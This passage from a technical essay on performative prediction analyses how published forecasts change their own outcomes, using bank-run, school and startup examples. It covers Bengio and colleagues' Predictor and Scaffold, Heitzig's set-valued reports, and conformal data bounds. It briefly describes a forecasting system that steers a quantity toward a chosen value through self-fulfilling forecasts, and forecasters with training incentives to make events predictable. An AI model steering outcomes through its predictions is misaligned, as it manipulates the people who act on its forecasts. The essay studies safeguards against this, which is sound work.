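The Predictor treats the published forecast as an input set by an outside party, so it estimates the bank's chance of failure separately for a published forecast of 40% and for one of 50%. Given correct information about how people react, an ideal Predictor queried on every possible forecast would return the whole response function. That function is unique even though it has three self-consistent forecasts.

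Events after publication also never affect the Predictor's rewards or penalties during the current training run, although they can become ordinary data for a later one. The Predictor therefore has no training incentive to make events more predictable, unlike the forecaster with the squared penalty.

Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold to publish a forecast $q$ that the Predictor would still give if told that $q$ had been published. They note that several such self-consistent forecasts may exist, or none. If there are several, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can publish a forecast that is close to self-consistent.

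It can also stay silent. The Scaffold withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least some threshold compared with silence. The table applies this test to the bank, where the harm is the bank's failure, which has a 30% probability if no forecast is published.

| Published forecast | Probability of failure | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
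| none | 30% | 0 |
| 3.3% | 3.3% | −2.5 |
| 46.7% | 46.7% | +0.7 |
| 100% | 100% | very large |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the forecast of 3.3% passes. With a threshold of 1, the forecast of 46.7% also passes, so the Scaffold needs another criterion to choose between them. A preference for low harm would select 3.3%. A preference for the most predictable outcome might sound neutral, but it would select 100% if the harm test did not block it. The people who write the criteria therefore determine which forecast is selected. Unlike the promises that rule out deflation, these criteria operate every time the system publishes, so auditors can observe them.

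Bengio and colleagues also give an example with infinitely many self-consistent forecasts. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast, kept between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-consistent. A system could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. Every forecast would be correct, and the number would stay near 10.

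Bengio and colleagues want training to satisfy a symmetry condition that makes such steering harder. If the prior treats two sets of future outcomes as interchangeable, swapping them should make no difference. In the example, a Predictor with this symmetry must give forecasts at 5 and −5 that add up to 100%. Steering toward 10 breaks the condition because it requires a forecast of 75% at both, which adds up to 150%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that steering toward zero satisfies the condition, so the symmetry rules out some choices but still leaves more than one.

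The posterior's uniqueness also depends on the prior. In the same example, if nobody specifies what the system will publish, the posterior chance of moving up from any position is 50%, because the prior gives every published forecast equal probability. A prior that gave probability 1 to one self-consistent forecast would make that forecast the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call for a neutral prior and do not analyze deliberate manipulation of the prior or the data.

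The posterior is unique over the whole range of forecasts, but the trained Predictor may not be accurate over all of it. The argument for its accuracy assumes that it approaches the posterior on questions that typically arise in use, but may be overconfident on rare ones. Questions about forecasts that nobody has published could easily be rare.

Even a perfect posterior can hide extra solutions. Suppose that past records don't show whether the rescuer's lending has a limit, and that the posterior gives equal odds to a limit of 30 points and to no limit at all. For a published forecast $p$ between 25% and 80%, the average of the two response functions is

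$$\tfrac12(1.6p - 0.28) + \tfrac12(0.02 + 0.4p) = p - 0.13.$$

This is always below $p$, and the average stays below $p$ for higher forecasts too. The Scaffold would therefore find only one self-consistent forecast, 3.3%, although the Predictor assigns a 50% chance to there being three. To detect that possibility, the Scaffold would have to query the cases with and without a limit separately.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

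Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no choice about which set to report. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event after the system reports the set $C$, and let $f(\varnothing)$ be the baseline probability if it declines to answer. A set with one member is an ordinary forecast.

Requiring that $f(C)$ belong to $C$ is not enough. For the bank, the disjoint sets $\{0.033\}$ and $\{1\}$ both meet that condition, so the system would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives readers no information.

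Heitzig therefore considers what readers may do with the answer. They can narrow the set to any part of it, $C'$, and act as if that had been the report. The set should contain exactly the probabilities that can result:

$$C = \Phi(C), \qquad \Phi(C) = \{\,f(C') : C' \subseteq C\,\}.$$

The operator $\Phi$ preserves order however erratically people react, meaning that if $A$ is contained in $B$, then $\Phi(A)$ is contained in $\Phi(B)$. This follows because every subset of $A$ is also a subset of $B$.

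A theorem of Knaster and Tarski then shows that a smallest solution exists. Let $M$ be the intersection of all sets $C$ for which $\Phi(C)$ is contained in $C$. There is at least one such set, the full range from 0 to 1. Since $M$ is contained in each $C$, $\Phi(M)$ is contained in $\Phi(C)$ and therefore in $C$, so $\Phi(M)$ is contained in $M$. Applying $\Phi$ again shows that $\Phi(\Phi(M))$ is contained in $\Phi(M)$, so $\Phi(M)$ is itself one of the sets $C$ and must contain $M$. Therefore $\Phi(M) = M$. Every other solution is also one of the sets $C$, so it contains $M$. The set $M$ can't be empty, because it always includes the baseline.

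This works even where no single forecast comes true. Suppose the school whose help raises a student's chance of graduating from 40% to 80% helps when the lowest number in the set is 60% or less, and helps nobody when there is no forecast. The smallest solution is then the set $\{40\%, 80\%\}$, where each number is the student's chance of graduating under some reading of the answer.

To make the answers easier to report, Heitzig also restricts them to intervals. Suppose that the response function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that a reported range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values. The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly updating from the baseline.

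The bank's response function meets the first two conditions, and the third is a plausible assumption about depositors. Updating from a baseline of 30% leads to 3.3%, so the system reports "between 3.3% and 30%". The resulting risk is between 3.3% and 20% if depositors act on any part of that range, and 30% if they ignore the answer.

The report omits the forecasts of 46.7% and 100%, which would also come true. With a baseline of 46%, the answer would be 3.3% to 46%, and with a baseline of 47% it would be 47% to 100%. A one-point error in estimating what happens without a forecast can turn a mild warning into an alarming one. In the interest-rate example, the same updating leads to the target from any baseline above −2%, without revealing the unintended steady state.

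Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline will not reach the other solutions. This argument resembles Woodford's defence of the inflation target and has the same weakness, because a new rumour could push depositors past 46.7%.

A variant avoids the omission by reporting the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. In Heitzig's example of a startup whose investors read the forecast, the baseline is 40%, and success chances of 10%, 80% and 90% are self-consistent. The basic answer covers 10% to about 26%, plus a few scattered values up to 40%, but leaves out 80% and 90%, while the variant reports 10% to 90%.

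For the bank, the variant's interval would run from 3.3% to 100%. This range hides nothing, but it gives depositors little guidance, and those who act on its upper end will cause the bank to fail. Heitzig takes the choice of forecast away from the system, but it passes partly to the readers and partly to the designer, who decides between the two versions. The variant also needs a list of all self-consistent forecasts before it can start, so it requires the same global search as a proof of uniqueness.

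Both versions exist and are unique for any response function, but computing them requires knowing how people would react to reports the system has never made. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because outcomes show only how people reacted to the report they received. Heitzig also offers the basic version as a criterion for the Scaffold, but the Scaffold publishes a single forecast, so it would still need a way to turn the set into one.

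### How much data a guarantee needs

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study sets of possible outcomes instead of sets of probabilities. A lender might predict that a borrower will repay, that the borrower will default, or, when unsure, that either could happen. They want the set to contain the true outcome at least, say, 90% of the time once repeated retraining has settled on a stable predictor.

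Their results depend on a number $L$ that limits how much the probabilities of outcomes can change per unit of change in the predictor. If $L$ is below one for all predictors considered, the guarantee is achievable, but the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, which is four times the usual amount when $L$ is 0.5 and a hundred times when it is 0.9. If $L$ is one or more, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee the required accuracy in every such environment without sometimes giving the useless answer that anything could happen.

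The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In one, the event's probability is, say, one percentage point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%. In the other, it is one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. The two probabilities differ by at most two points at any forecast, but the only stable forecast is 99% in the first environment and 1% in the second.

For the bank, the limit has to cover the steep middle of the response function, so $L$ is 1.6 and the guarantee doesn't apply. A developer who measured depositors' reactions only near 3.3% would find a slope of 0.4 and conclude that about three times the usual amount of data was enough.
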